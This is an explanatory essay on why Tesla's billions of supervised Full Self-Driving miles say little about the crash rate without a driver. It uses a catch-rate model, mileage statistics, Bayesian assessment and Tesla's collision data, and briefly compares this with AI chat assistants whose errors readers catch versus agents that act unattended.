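# Supervised driving mileage as evidence for driverless safety, and the parallel with AI chat and AI agents

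## What supervised mileage is and what it is said to prove

Supervised mileage is the distance that driving software covers while a person in the car watches the road and is responsible for correcting the software. Driverless mileage is the distance it covers when nobody in the car is able or required to correct it. Tesla customers had driven more than ten billion supervised miles by May 2026. The company's chief executive, Elon Musk, has for a decade named totals of roughly that size as the threshold for cars that need no one at the wheel. Critics doubt that any number of supervised miles can show that a car is ready to drive without supervision. The same dispute over evidence arises whenever people supervise a machine at first and then propose to let it run unsupervised. It now arises with language models, which used to write answers for people to read and have begun to carry out tasks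 unattended.

### Who drives at Level 2 and at Level 4

SAE, an international engineering association, defines the six-level scale that engineers and regulators use for driving automation in its standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation on any road. At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch the road the whole time and stays responsible for the driving. At Level 4 the system does the entire driving task within set limits, such as one part of a city, and does not need a human to take over. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes the user's role in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "system drives, you ride" at Level 4.

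At Level 2, the person in the seat is still the driver, though people outside the industry often find this odd because that person may go many miles without touching anything. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". It describes a level as half of a promise that the developer makes to the public. The other half is the operating domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather for which the developer designed the system.

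SAE defines each level by the role that the design assigns to the human and to the machine, regardless of what either actually does on a given day. The scale therefore doesn't rank ability, and a Level 4 system is not necessarily a better driver than a Level 2 system. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it.

Tesla makes this point in its *Article 39* submission, where it asks European regulators for exemptions from the European rules on driver assistance. It quotes the standard's statement that a level "expresses the design intention for the feature". Tesla argues that a system can handle complicated city streets and still be Level 2, as long as its maker requires a driver to supervise it and take responsibility for the result.

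Tesla is right about the standard. Neither a Level 2 nor a Level 4 label is evidence of how well the software would drive by itself, since a company could in principle change the label without altering any code. The change would affect who is responsible for the driving. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) contrasts Tesla with Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo takes legal responsibility for what its cars do on the road, while Tesla does not take it for the system it sells to customers. Before a company accepts that responsibility, it needs some reason other than the level to think the software is safe alone. The reason Musk has offered most often is mileage.

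### Ten billion miles with a driver watching

Those miles come from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system for highways and city streets. Eight cameras feed a computer in the car, which runs a neural network that Tesla trained to imitate good human driving. According to Tesla, the system changes lanes, takes exits, responds to traffic lights, negotiates roundabouts and turns at junctions. A cabin camera and a sensor that detects grip on the steering wheel check that the driver is paying attention. If the driver ignores a series of warnings, the car slows to a stop.

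Tesla sold the product as "Full Self-Driving Capability" from 2016 and added "(Supervised)" to the name only in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla's self-driving* (2026).

The mileage has grown quickly. Tesla reported nearly 6 billion miles at the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), and 8.2 billion by February 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). The total passed ten billion in May. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD* puts it at 10.03 billion that week, including 3.7 billion in cities, and growing by roughly 29 million a day. If the fleet kept up that pace, it had added another six billion miles by the start of December.

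The running total combines miles driven since 2020 with many versions of the software and on different computers. Most of those miles were driven by versions that have since been replaced. In April 2026 Musk conceded that Hardware 3, the computer in about four million Teslas, "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", as quoted by The Next Web. Some of the ten billion miles therefore come from cars that will never drive unsupervised unless Tesla replaces their computers.

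Tesla's Robotaxi service, which carries paying passengers in a handful of American cities, had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by October 2026, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). That is less than one mile for every five thousand supervised ones. In December the company announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) points out that Tesla did not make clear whether that figure includes miles with a supervisor on board. "Autonomous" can cover both kinds of mile, so the total doesn't show how many were unsupervised.

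### Musk's two targets

The first target dates from July 2016. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, a statement of company strategy, Musk (2016) predicted that "worldwide regulatory approval will require something on the order of 6 billion miles". He reported that "fleet learning" was then running at just over 3 million miles a day, using miles from Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assistance system. At that rate, six billion miles would have taken about five and a half years. Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles* reports that Musk was still giving owners the same number years later, while Tesla was testing a beta version of FSD with customers.

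Musk gave the larger figure in January 2026, just after Tesla had missed its goal of offering unsupervised driving by the end of 2025. Paul Beisel, who had worked at Apple and the carmaker Rivian, had argued online that rivals could not catch up with Tesla through simulation and limited road testing. Musk agreed in a post that Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk* quotes in full. He wrote that "safe unsupervised self-driving" requires "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". The long tail is the many situations that are each very rare, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry, but so numerous together that a large fleet meets some of them every day.

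In 2016 Musk was estimating how much driving regulators would want to see before they gave approval, and ten years later he was estimating how much driving the neural network needed to learn from. He gave no calculation for either figure. Electrek called the new number a moved goalpost, which may be fair given the history of Tesla's promises, but the two figures measure different things.

Tesla did not let customers' cars drive unsupervised when the mileage counter passed the mark, so something other than total mileage now governs the timing. Musk had already said in April that this would not happen before the last quarter of 2026. In October Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, moved the date to the second quarter of 2027. Lambert notes that Elluswamy was referring to cars that owners place in Tesla's Robotaxi fleet, which would drive alone only where that service already runs. *Elon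 Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that on December 3 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year".

### Miles as training data and miles as proof

Musk's two figures correspond to two different uses of a mile, which people regularly conflate in public discussion. *Master Plan, Part Deux* conflated them too, moving in two sentences from what regulators would require to how fast the fleet was learning.

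A mile's value as training data depends on what the network can learn from it. Cars on ordinary roads encounter strange situations that no engineer would think to stage, and a company with a large fleet can collect many examples of each. Even Tesla's critics tend to accept this. Electrek calls data collection on such a scale "genuinely valuable" for training, but says that a mileage counter cannot show when the system is ready to take full responsibility.

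Supervised miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that they reveal how often the software fails, which depends on whether its failures are recorded. An event that is useful for training can be missing from the safety record. Suppose the software starts to turn across the path of an oncoming van, and the driver seizes the wheel in time. This may be one of the most useful moments of the month for training, since it gives the network an example of a mistake it makes. An examiner who had to grab the wheel like this during a driving test would fail the candidate. But because the car did not crash, a crash statistic counts the mile in the software's favor, along with the uneventful ones.

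The more useful supervised miles are as training data, the more the software changes, and the weaker those miles become as evidence about the version now on the road. A company might have all the data it needs to build a safe driver and still not know whether the driver it built is safe.

### From few crashes to no driver

The disputed inference has three steps:

1. The software has driven billions of miles.
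2. Over those miles the cars crashed rarely, and less often than cars that people drive themselves.
3. The software is therefore safe enough to drive with nobody watching.

Tesla asserts the first two steps firmly, though with caveats about the second. On its website, Tesla concedes that its estimate of the average American crash rate rests on assumptions that may skew it in either direction, but still calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable". Its executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that two US senators asked NHTSA to examine that comparison after a Reuters investigation found that Tesla had counted its own crashes more narrowly than everyone else's. Even if every figure were correct, the conclusion about driving with nobody watching would need a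 separate argument.

Tesla does not draw that conclusion in its more formal statements. In 2016 Musk described Autopilot as safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", a claim about the software together with an attentive human. In November 2025 the company wrote on its safety page that a collision is less likely when the system is on and "under your active supervision", as quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025).

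Tesla goes further in its European submission, where it lists the driver's ability to take over, and the monitoring that keeps the driver attentive, among the causes of its low collision rates. It argues that judging the product only by how well the software executes maneuvers would be "a fundamental mischaracterization". This is a reasonable case for approving a supervised product, since regulators have to judge the combination of driver and software that will be on the road. But the same collision rates cannot simply carry over to a car with no driver, because Tesla itself attributes them partly to the driver.

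The objection to this inference is that the crash count reflects the system and the human together, so it does not show how often the system would have crashed alone. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025), a safety researcher's critique of Tesla's figures, runs into this problem when comparing them with Waymo's, because a Tesla has a human who is supposed to be supervising and a Waymo does not. With a good supervisor, the crash count could be much the same whether the software hardly ever needs correcting or relies on the driver to rescue it every few days.

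### The same question about AI agents

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. Most people first used one as a chat assistant, where a person reads the model's output before acting on it. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions itself, through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The same model can serve in both roles.

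Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to free space on a full laptop. The assistant suggests a command that clears temporary files but, because of a small mistake in a folder name, would also delete ten years of family photographs. The person reads the command, recognizes the folder name and doesn't run it, so nothing is lost. An agent with shell access, given the same request, writes the same command and runs it, deleting the photographs before anyone has read it. The model made the same mistake both times, but only the second case would appear in a record of harm. People have used chat assistants on a vast scale, mostly without disaster. How much that record should reassure anyone about giving the same models a shell or an inbox depends on how many bad commands were stopped by the people reading them.

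## What a crash rate with a supervisor implies about the rate without one

Crash counts leave out the crashes that supervising drivers prevent. Simple algebra shows how much those prevented crashes matter for predicting the same cars' crash rate without a supervisor.

### The two crash rates

The calculation needs four quantities. Three are rates per million miles, and the catch rate is a share between 0 and 1.

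- *f* is the rate of software failures that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, such as a turn across the path of an oncoming van.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of those failures that the supervisor corrects in time.
- *b* is the rate of crashes that happen whatever the supervisor does, for example when a lorry runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light.
- *t* is the rate of crashes that the supervisor causes, or that come from confusion over who is driving. A driver may swerve to avoid a danger that the software was already handling, or may not notice that the system has switched itself off.

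The supervised crash rate, S, consists of the failures that the supervisor missed, the unavoidable crashes and the crashes that supervision caused:

S = (1 − c)f + b + t

Without a supervisor, every one of those failures becomes a crash, and the crashes that supervision caused disappear. The unsupervised crash rate, U, is therefore:

U = f + b

Subtracting one equation from the other gives U − S = cf − t, or:

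U = S − t + cf

The unsupervised crash rate equals the supervised rate, minus the rate of crashes that supervisors caused, plus the rate of crashes they prevented.

The term (1 − c)f has a precedent in work on road testing. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) treats a test car and its human supervisor as one system. The observed failure rate includes the software's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the human fails to deal with those failures. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to FSD (Supervised).

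### One supervised rate, many unsupervised ones

Suppose a hypothetical supervised fleet has 0.2 crashes per million miles, half of which would have happened whatever the supervisor did (b = 0.1), and supervisors cause none (t = 0). The other 0.1 crashes per million miles must come from software failures that supervisors missed. If supervisors miss half of all failures, the software failed 0.2 times per million miles, but if they miss only one in a hundred, it failed 10 times per million miles.

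| Catch rate (c) | Failures per million miles (f) | Crashes averted (cf) | Supervised rate (S) | Unsupervised rate (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 10.1 |

With a catch rate of 0.5, removing the supervisor makes the cars crash one and a half times as often. With a catch rate of 0.99, they crash about fifty times as often, or once every 99,000 miles. The supervised crash rate, S, is the same in every row of the table, so it can't show which catch rate is correct. Driving more miles would measure S more precisely but would not help distinguish the rows.

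As long as supervisors cause no crashes, the unsupervised crash rate U is at least as high as the supervised rate S. A good supervised record therefore gives only a lower bound on U, but justifying the driver's removal requires an upper bound.

The estimate of the failure rate is most uncertain when supervisors catch nearly every failure. If the catch rate is 0.995 instead of 0.99, the same supervised crash rate implies 20 failures per million miles instead of 10. An analyst would have to know the catch rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, which is a lot to expect from any study of human attention.

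The missing information has to come from measurements of how often supervisors catch failures, or from counterfactual simulation, which replays recorded interventions in software to estimate how many crashes they averted. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains why averted crashes are hard to count. The paper analyzes a software monitor that can overrule a car's planned move, but the difficulty is the same with a human supervisor. An intervention changes what happens next, so an analyst can't observe whether there would have been a crash without it. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. The analyst has to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened from data recorded before the intervention, and the answer depends partly on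 the model used.

Salako and Muhammad also found that records without enough detail can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their example is a log that records each failure of the monitor but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. A mileage total with a crash count gives even less detail than that log.

### When supervision adds crashes

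A supervised crash rate can also overstate the driverless rate, because supervisors sometimes cause crashes that the software would have avoided. In 2018 a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, saw a car on the left move abruptly towards the Waymo vehicle's lane. The driver took control and steered into the lane on the right, where a motorcyclist had just started to overtake. The vehicle's rear bumper hit the motorcycle and injured the rider. According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a simulation showed that the software would have slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided a collision. Waymo ran the simulation and had an interest in the result, but the sequence of events is plausible, and some crashes of this kind are likely in any supervised fleet.

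If supervisors in the same fleet (S = 0.2, b = 0.1) cause 0.08 crashes per million miles, that leaves 0.02 from failures they missed. If they catch half the failures, the software fails 0.04 times per million miles, and U is 0.14. The cars would then crash 30% less often without supervisors, so the supervised record understates how safe the software is.

This result depends on a fairly low catch rate. At c = 0.8, the supervisors in this example avert as many crashes as they cause, so the supervised and unsupervised rates are equal. At c = 0.99, the unsupervised rate is 2.1 crashes per million miles, ten times the supervised rate, even though supervisors still cause 0.08 crashes per million miles.

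The supervised rate can also understate the software's danger by more than it can overstate it. U cannot fall below b, which is 0.1 here, so the supervised rate can be at most twice U, but there is no limit to how many times larger U can be than the supervised rate. To argue that supervised mileage makes the software look worse than it is, a company would have to show that its supervisors cause more crashes than they prevent. That argument would be awkward for Tesla, which has told European regulators that the driver's ability to take over is one reason for its low collision rates.

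### Same roads, same software, same supervisors

U = S − t + cf is true by definition for a given set of miles. Using it to predict how cars will do on other miles requires the conditions to stay the same, and they rarely do.

*Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) criticizes calculations that use a single accident rate for all driving, because the rate in heavy rain may be very different from the rate on a sunny day. A car that crashes 0.1 times per million miles in easy conditions and 5 times in hard ones would have an overall rate of about 0.2 if 2% of its miles were hard. If 10% were hard, the rate would be about 0.6 with the same software. A customer who turns the system off when a storm begins keeps hard miles out of the supervised record, while a driverless taxi company can restrict its cars to easy streets. A change in the mix of roads could therefore move the unsupervised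 rate in either direction.

Tesla's ten billion miles also span years of software updates, and safety now depends on the latest version. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns against assuming that the latest version is at least as good as the average of the earlier ones. The failure rate can fall over many updates even if some of them made the software less safe. A forecast that extends the trend would miss a bad update until the next failure came surprisingly early.

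The assumption about supervisors is the least secure. Zhao and colleagues expect better software to make drivers less able to intervene, because they lose track of what is happening around the car or trust the car too much. Koopman and Osyk likewise argue that supervising a car becomes harder as its software matures. In the model, if engineers cut failures from 10 to 2 per million miles while the catch rate falls from 0.99 to 0.95, supervisors still miss 0.1 failures per million miles. S therefore stays at 0.2, while U falls from 10.1 to 2.1. If the catch rate fell to 0.9 instead, S would rise to 0.3 even though the software failed a fifth as often.

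The supervised crash rate can also fall because supervisors catch more failures, even if the software doesn't improve. If a stricter attention monitor raises the catch rate from 0.9 to 0.95 and the software still fails once per million miles, S falls from 0.2 to 0.15 and U remains 1.1.

The model also simplifies by using a single average *c* for every kind of failure. A supervisor has more time to correct a slow drift towards the kerb than a sudden swerve at highway speed. The failures that supervisors miss may also be the more violent ones, so an analyst would ideally apply the model to minor and major collisions separately.

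### How many miles it takes to measure a rate

The problems described so far are biases, which more mileage would not remove. Sampling error is a separate problem that arises because crashes are partly a matter of luck, and it shrinks as mileage grows. Much of the argument about how many miles are enough concerns only sampling error.

The rule of three is the simplest way to estimate how high a crash rate could be after a run of miles without a crash. If a car has a probability *r* of crashing in any given mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small *r* this is close to e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn = 3. So if a fleet's true crash rate were above 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a crash. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

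*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the distance is ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

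Demonstrating safety takes the fewest miles when a car has a perfect record. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a car is 20% safer than human drivers, about 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of showing it statistically, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. Comparisons based on injuries or crashes require far fewer miles because both are more common than deaths.

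| What the miles are to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone before putting cars on sale. They estimated that 100 cars would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Jones (2025) called that figure "just silly" because a company can use more than 100 cars. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. Tesla's customers were driving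 29 million miles a day in May, and at that rate they would cover the distance in about ten months.

Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to prove a car safe enough before allowing it into mass use, which is a different problem from judging a fleet that has already been in wide use for some time. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reply in full. Tesla doesn't fit neatly into either case, because its fleet is already in wide use as a supervised product and the company wants approval for an unsupervised one. Jones is right that a large customer fleet overcomes the shortage of miles, but the software and a human driver drove those miles together.

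Kalra and Paddock note in passing that developers almost always test with trained operators ready to take control, and that a developer can analyze an incident afterwards to assess what the car would have done alone. Their formula bounds the unsupervised crash rate U only if "failure" includes the crashes that operators averted. If only actual crashes are counted, it bounds the supervised rate S.

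If the illustrative fleet drove ten billion miles at 0.2 crashes per million, it would have 2,000 crashes, enough to place the supervised rate S between about 0.19 and 0.21 with 95% confidence. If the catch rate were known to be 0.9, the unsupervised rate U would be between about 1.0 and 1.2. If the catch rate could be anything between 0.5 and 0.99, U could be anything between 0.3 and 10.1. Driving a hundred times as many miles would make the first range for U ten times narrower but would barely change the second.

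Driverless miles have no such gap. Two million of them, roughly what Tesla's Robotaxi service had driven by October, would produce about 20 crashes if U were 10.1 and probably none or one if it were 0.3. Two million driverless miles would distinguish those two possibilities better than ten billion supervised ones, provided that the cars drive on comparable roads, but they are far too few to estimate the rate of deaths.

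### Evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything engineers knew about a car before it began to drive. Strigini considers this unrealistic, since nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, which justify some confidence in it beforehand. In the remarks that Jones quotes, Strigini recalls a 1993 paper with Bev Littlewood on commercial aircraft. They found that the limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence people already had in a claim of one accident per billion flying hours.

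Bayesian inference is the natural way to combine earlier knowledge with test results. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and revises it as evidence comes in. Choosing the prior is the difficult part. When failures are so rare that a test may contain none, the result depends heavily on the prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions.

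*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence can support, for instance "I am 90% confident that this car meets its engineering goal". Infinitely many priors are compatible with that statement, and the method reports the result for the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

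Let *p* be the death rate per mile that the company wants to claim it does not exceed, ε the stricter rate that its engineers were aiming for, and θ the initial confidence that they achieved it. In the worst case consistent with this, the car either only just meets the goal, with a rate of ε, or only just misses the claim, with a rate a shade above *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the claim is true is at least:

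θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the company wants to claim the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the engineers were aiming for a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that they succeeded (odds of 9 to 1) needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1). That is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, and one who starts at 95% needs none.

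This is useful to a company that has good evidence from other sources, such as a simple backup system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. It also shows how much of the final confidence comes from that other evidence. If the assessor knows nothing more, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal.

The method's estimates become much more pessimistic after an accident. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles are needed to claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death during testing. The classical method requires 243 million miles, while theirs, with 90% initial confidence, requires 3.9 billion. Popov considers the method too brittle for practical use, because in his trials two accidents in 500 miles made its predictions absurdly pessimistic. He also found that with no accidents it can be slightly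 more optimistic than a model that gives each driving condition its own accident rate. The method is therefore guaranteed to be cautious only if a single rate is an acceptable description of all driving, which is doubtful for cars.

### Carrying a record over to new conditions

Engineers disagree about how much a safety record proves after the system changes. Chambers, a systems engineer, takes the strictest view, that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any safety claim based on operating hours. On that view, nearly all of Tesla's mileage already fails as proof of safety.

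Zhao and colleagues look for a position between discarding the old record and accepting it in full. They suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death and is about to move to City B. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no less safe in City B, it needs no new testing there. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death in City B. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply if the car stays in City A and receives new software.

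The car needs more miles in City B than it needed in City A, even though it started in City A with no record. The engineering evidence gave the assessor a specific reason to be 90% confident about City A, while the only thing known about City B is that it is probably no worse. Beyond a certain point, extra miles in City A even increase the number required in City B, because an extraordinarily good record in City A strengthens the suspicion that it was the easier place to drive.

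More recent work gives old evidence a modest value when there are good reasons to reuse it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a winter and will continue in the same city in summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse and, unlike the earlier work, also allows some initial confidence about the new conditions. Here, 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. Each further winter situation adds less, and the assessor's initial beliefs limit the total. The calculation assumes that the software does not change.

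Removing the supervisor is also a change of conditions, so the same reasoning applies. To reuse supervised miles, an assessor must believe that the unsupervised rate is no worse than the supervised one. Since U = S − t + cf, that is true only if supervisors cause at least as many crashes as they avert. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the supervised car meets its goal, but gives this belief about supervisors a probability of 10% or less, the method of Zhao and colleagues yields no confidence in the driverless car, however many supervised miles it has driven. At 20%, after 69 million supervised miles without a death, their formula requires about 470 million driverless miles without one, which is more than the 275 million Kalra and Paddock require of a car with no record.

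## Crash-rate comparisons of supervised fleets

Tesla publishes two comparisons between FSD (Supervised) and human driving. On its public safety page, it compares the system with the average American car. It makes a much stronger case in its submission to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. There, Tesla compares its own cars with each other, separates four types of road, and gives the number of crashes and miles behind each rate, so anyone can check the calculation. Both documents concern the supervised crash rate, S. It helps to know how far S is below the crash rate of people driving themselves, and why, before asking what S implies about a car with no driver.

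### Teslas with and without FSD

In the submission, Tesla reports 382 major collisions over the 1.91 billion miles that its North American customers drove with FSD between January and October 2025, or about one every five million miles. The count covers only cars with Hardware 4, which replaced the computer that Musk has ruled out for unsupervised driving. A collision counts as major if it fires an airbag or another one-time restraint, so there is little to dispute about which crashes were serious.

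The comparison group is manually driven Teslas with automatic emergency braking and other active safety features. Those cars had 12,668 major collisions over 25 billion miles, or about one every two million miles.

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
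| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterials (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collectors (busier town streets) | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 0.39 (0.36–0.44) |

Chance does not explain differences of this size. Minor collisions, in which the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h without triggering a restraint, were also 48% to 59% less frequent with FSD, depending on the road. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, checking which mode each car was in, removing duplicate events and comparing the records with the cars' telemetry (the data they send back to the company).

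The figures are good evidence that Teslas crash less often when drivers supervise FSD than when they drive manually, but weaker evidence of why.

### How much the roads matter

Part of the reason is that highways, the safest roads per mile, account for 63% of FSD's miles but only 46% of manual miles. The ratio of 0.39 for all roads therefore makes FSD look safer than it is.

To correct for this, one can take FSD's rate on each type of road and weight it by the manual fleet's share of miles there:

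(0.457 × 0.118) + (0.100 × 0.144) + (0.330 × 0.383) + (0.113 × 0.597) ≈ 0.262

That is the rate FSD would have if people used it on the same mix of roads as they drive manually and its rate on each type of road stayed the same. Dividing it by the manual rate of 0.507 gives a ratio of about 0.52, so the reduction in major collisions shrinks from 61% to 48%. Tesla doesn't hide this, since its headline claims to RDW are the separate ratios for each type of road.

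Another way to make the correction is to apply the manual fleet's rates to FSD's actual miles, which gives about 750 major collisions, compared with the 382 that occurred. By either method, FSD with a driver watching has about half the major-collision rate of manual driving on the same types of road.

Tesla also reports that FSD is improving. On urban collectors, FSD's rate fell from 0.672 major collisions per million miles in 2024 to 0.383 in 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. On highways, FSD's rate rose from 0.101 to 0.118, though that could be chance. Tesla credits software updates for the improvement, but S would also fall if owners had become better at catching FSD's mistakes.

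Even this very large dataset contains few collisions when narrowed to look for the effect of a particular change. In October 2025, FSD had 1.16 major collisions per million miles on local roads, slightly above the manual fleet's 1.03. FSD's rate was based on 15 collisions in 13 million miles, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.65 to 1.91. Tesla warns against reading much into such small counts, and the same caution applies to months when FSD's rate is low.

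### Easier miles and different drivers

Road type is the only driving condition that Tesla adjusts for in its collision figures. It lists four others that it cannot currently separate across the whole fleet:

- traffic density and congestion
- weather and the state of the road surface
- time of day and lighting
- the complexity of the situation, such as turns across oncoming traffic, merges in heavy traffic and construction zones

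Tesla acknowledges that all four factors could affect when drivers choose to switch FSD on. It calls its results "observational associations" and says they are not the causal estimates a randomized experiment would give. This is more careful than anything on its public safety page.

Koopman raised the same problem in the November 2025 critique of that page, arguing that FSD is credited with easier miles. For example, it reportedly switches off in sun glare, which makes driving harder for people too. The difficult stretch then counts as manual driving, and so does any crash more than a few seconds into it. Drivers would create the same bias by taking over before each awkward junction, even if they used FSD on every journey.

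Koopman's objection about the drivers also still applies. People who pay for FSD may be older and more careful than other Tesla owners, or live in richer areas with better roads. Tesla does not mention driver characteristics when it lists the factors it did not control for. In a separate study of lane changes, Tesla restricted the manual group to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD, so both groups came from the same population of cars and owners. It states no such restriction for the collision study, where the manual group appears to include older Teslas and owners who have never used FSD.

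These differences could explain the whole result only if they made manual miles about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. Tesla's own data suggest this is possible. Among Tesla customers driving manually in cars with the same safety features, those in Europe had 45% fewer major collisions per highway mile than those in North America. FSD's advantage over manual driving on North American highways is also 45%. Differences in roads, traffic and drivers between the two continents can therefore produce a gap as large as FSD's, even when only highway miles are compared.

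Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, had already found a similar weakness in Tesla's figures for Autopilot. When Goodall adjusted them for road type and driver age, most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Tesla's submission adjusts for road type but not for driver age.

Tesla could settle much of this by giving FSD to a random sample of owners for a few months and comparing all their crashes, whether FSD was on or off, to those of owners who did not receive it. Using FSD mainly on easy miles would no longer make it look safer, because the FSD group's total would include crashes on hard miles where the driver had switched it off.

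### The average American car

The public safety page has problems that the RDW submission mostly avoids. Koopman quotes its headline claims as "7x fewer major collisions" and "7x fewer minor collisions" than the US average. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that are now standard, so nearly any new car would compare well with it.

The same page gave a fairer baseline, manually driven Teslas with active safety features. On highways, those cars drove 5 million miles per major collision, compared with 8.9 million for FSD and 1.5 million for the US average. Using them as the baseline reduces FSD's advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. The highway rates in the submission, 0.213 and 0.118, also give 1.8, so Tesla has answered the objection to its baseline there. The submission still compares FSD with early Teslas, which lack active safety features, as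 a stand-in for the average vehicle. That comparison gives reductions of 71% to 90%, based on only 189 collisions among the older cars.

The two sides of the public comparison also count different things. To estimate the US average, Tesla divided all the miles that Americans drove by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. The US count can therefore include a car with only a dented bumper if the other car was towed, whereas Tesla counts its own cars only when a restraint deploys. This difference raises the estimated US crash rate relative to Tesla's. Tesla notes that many crashes are never reported to police, which lowers the US estimate, but it does not work out which error is larger.

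Some of the apparent corroboration is also circular. The government data contain no figure for minor collisions that fits Tesla's definition, so Tesla assumed that the average American has the same ratio of minor to major collisions as a manually driven Tesla. It split the US average between highways and other roads in the same way. An error in the estimate for major collisions would therefore also affect the claims about minor collisions and about each kind of road.

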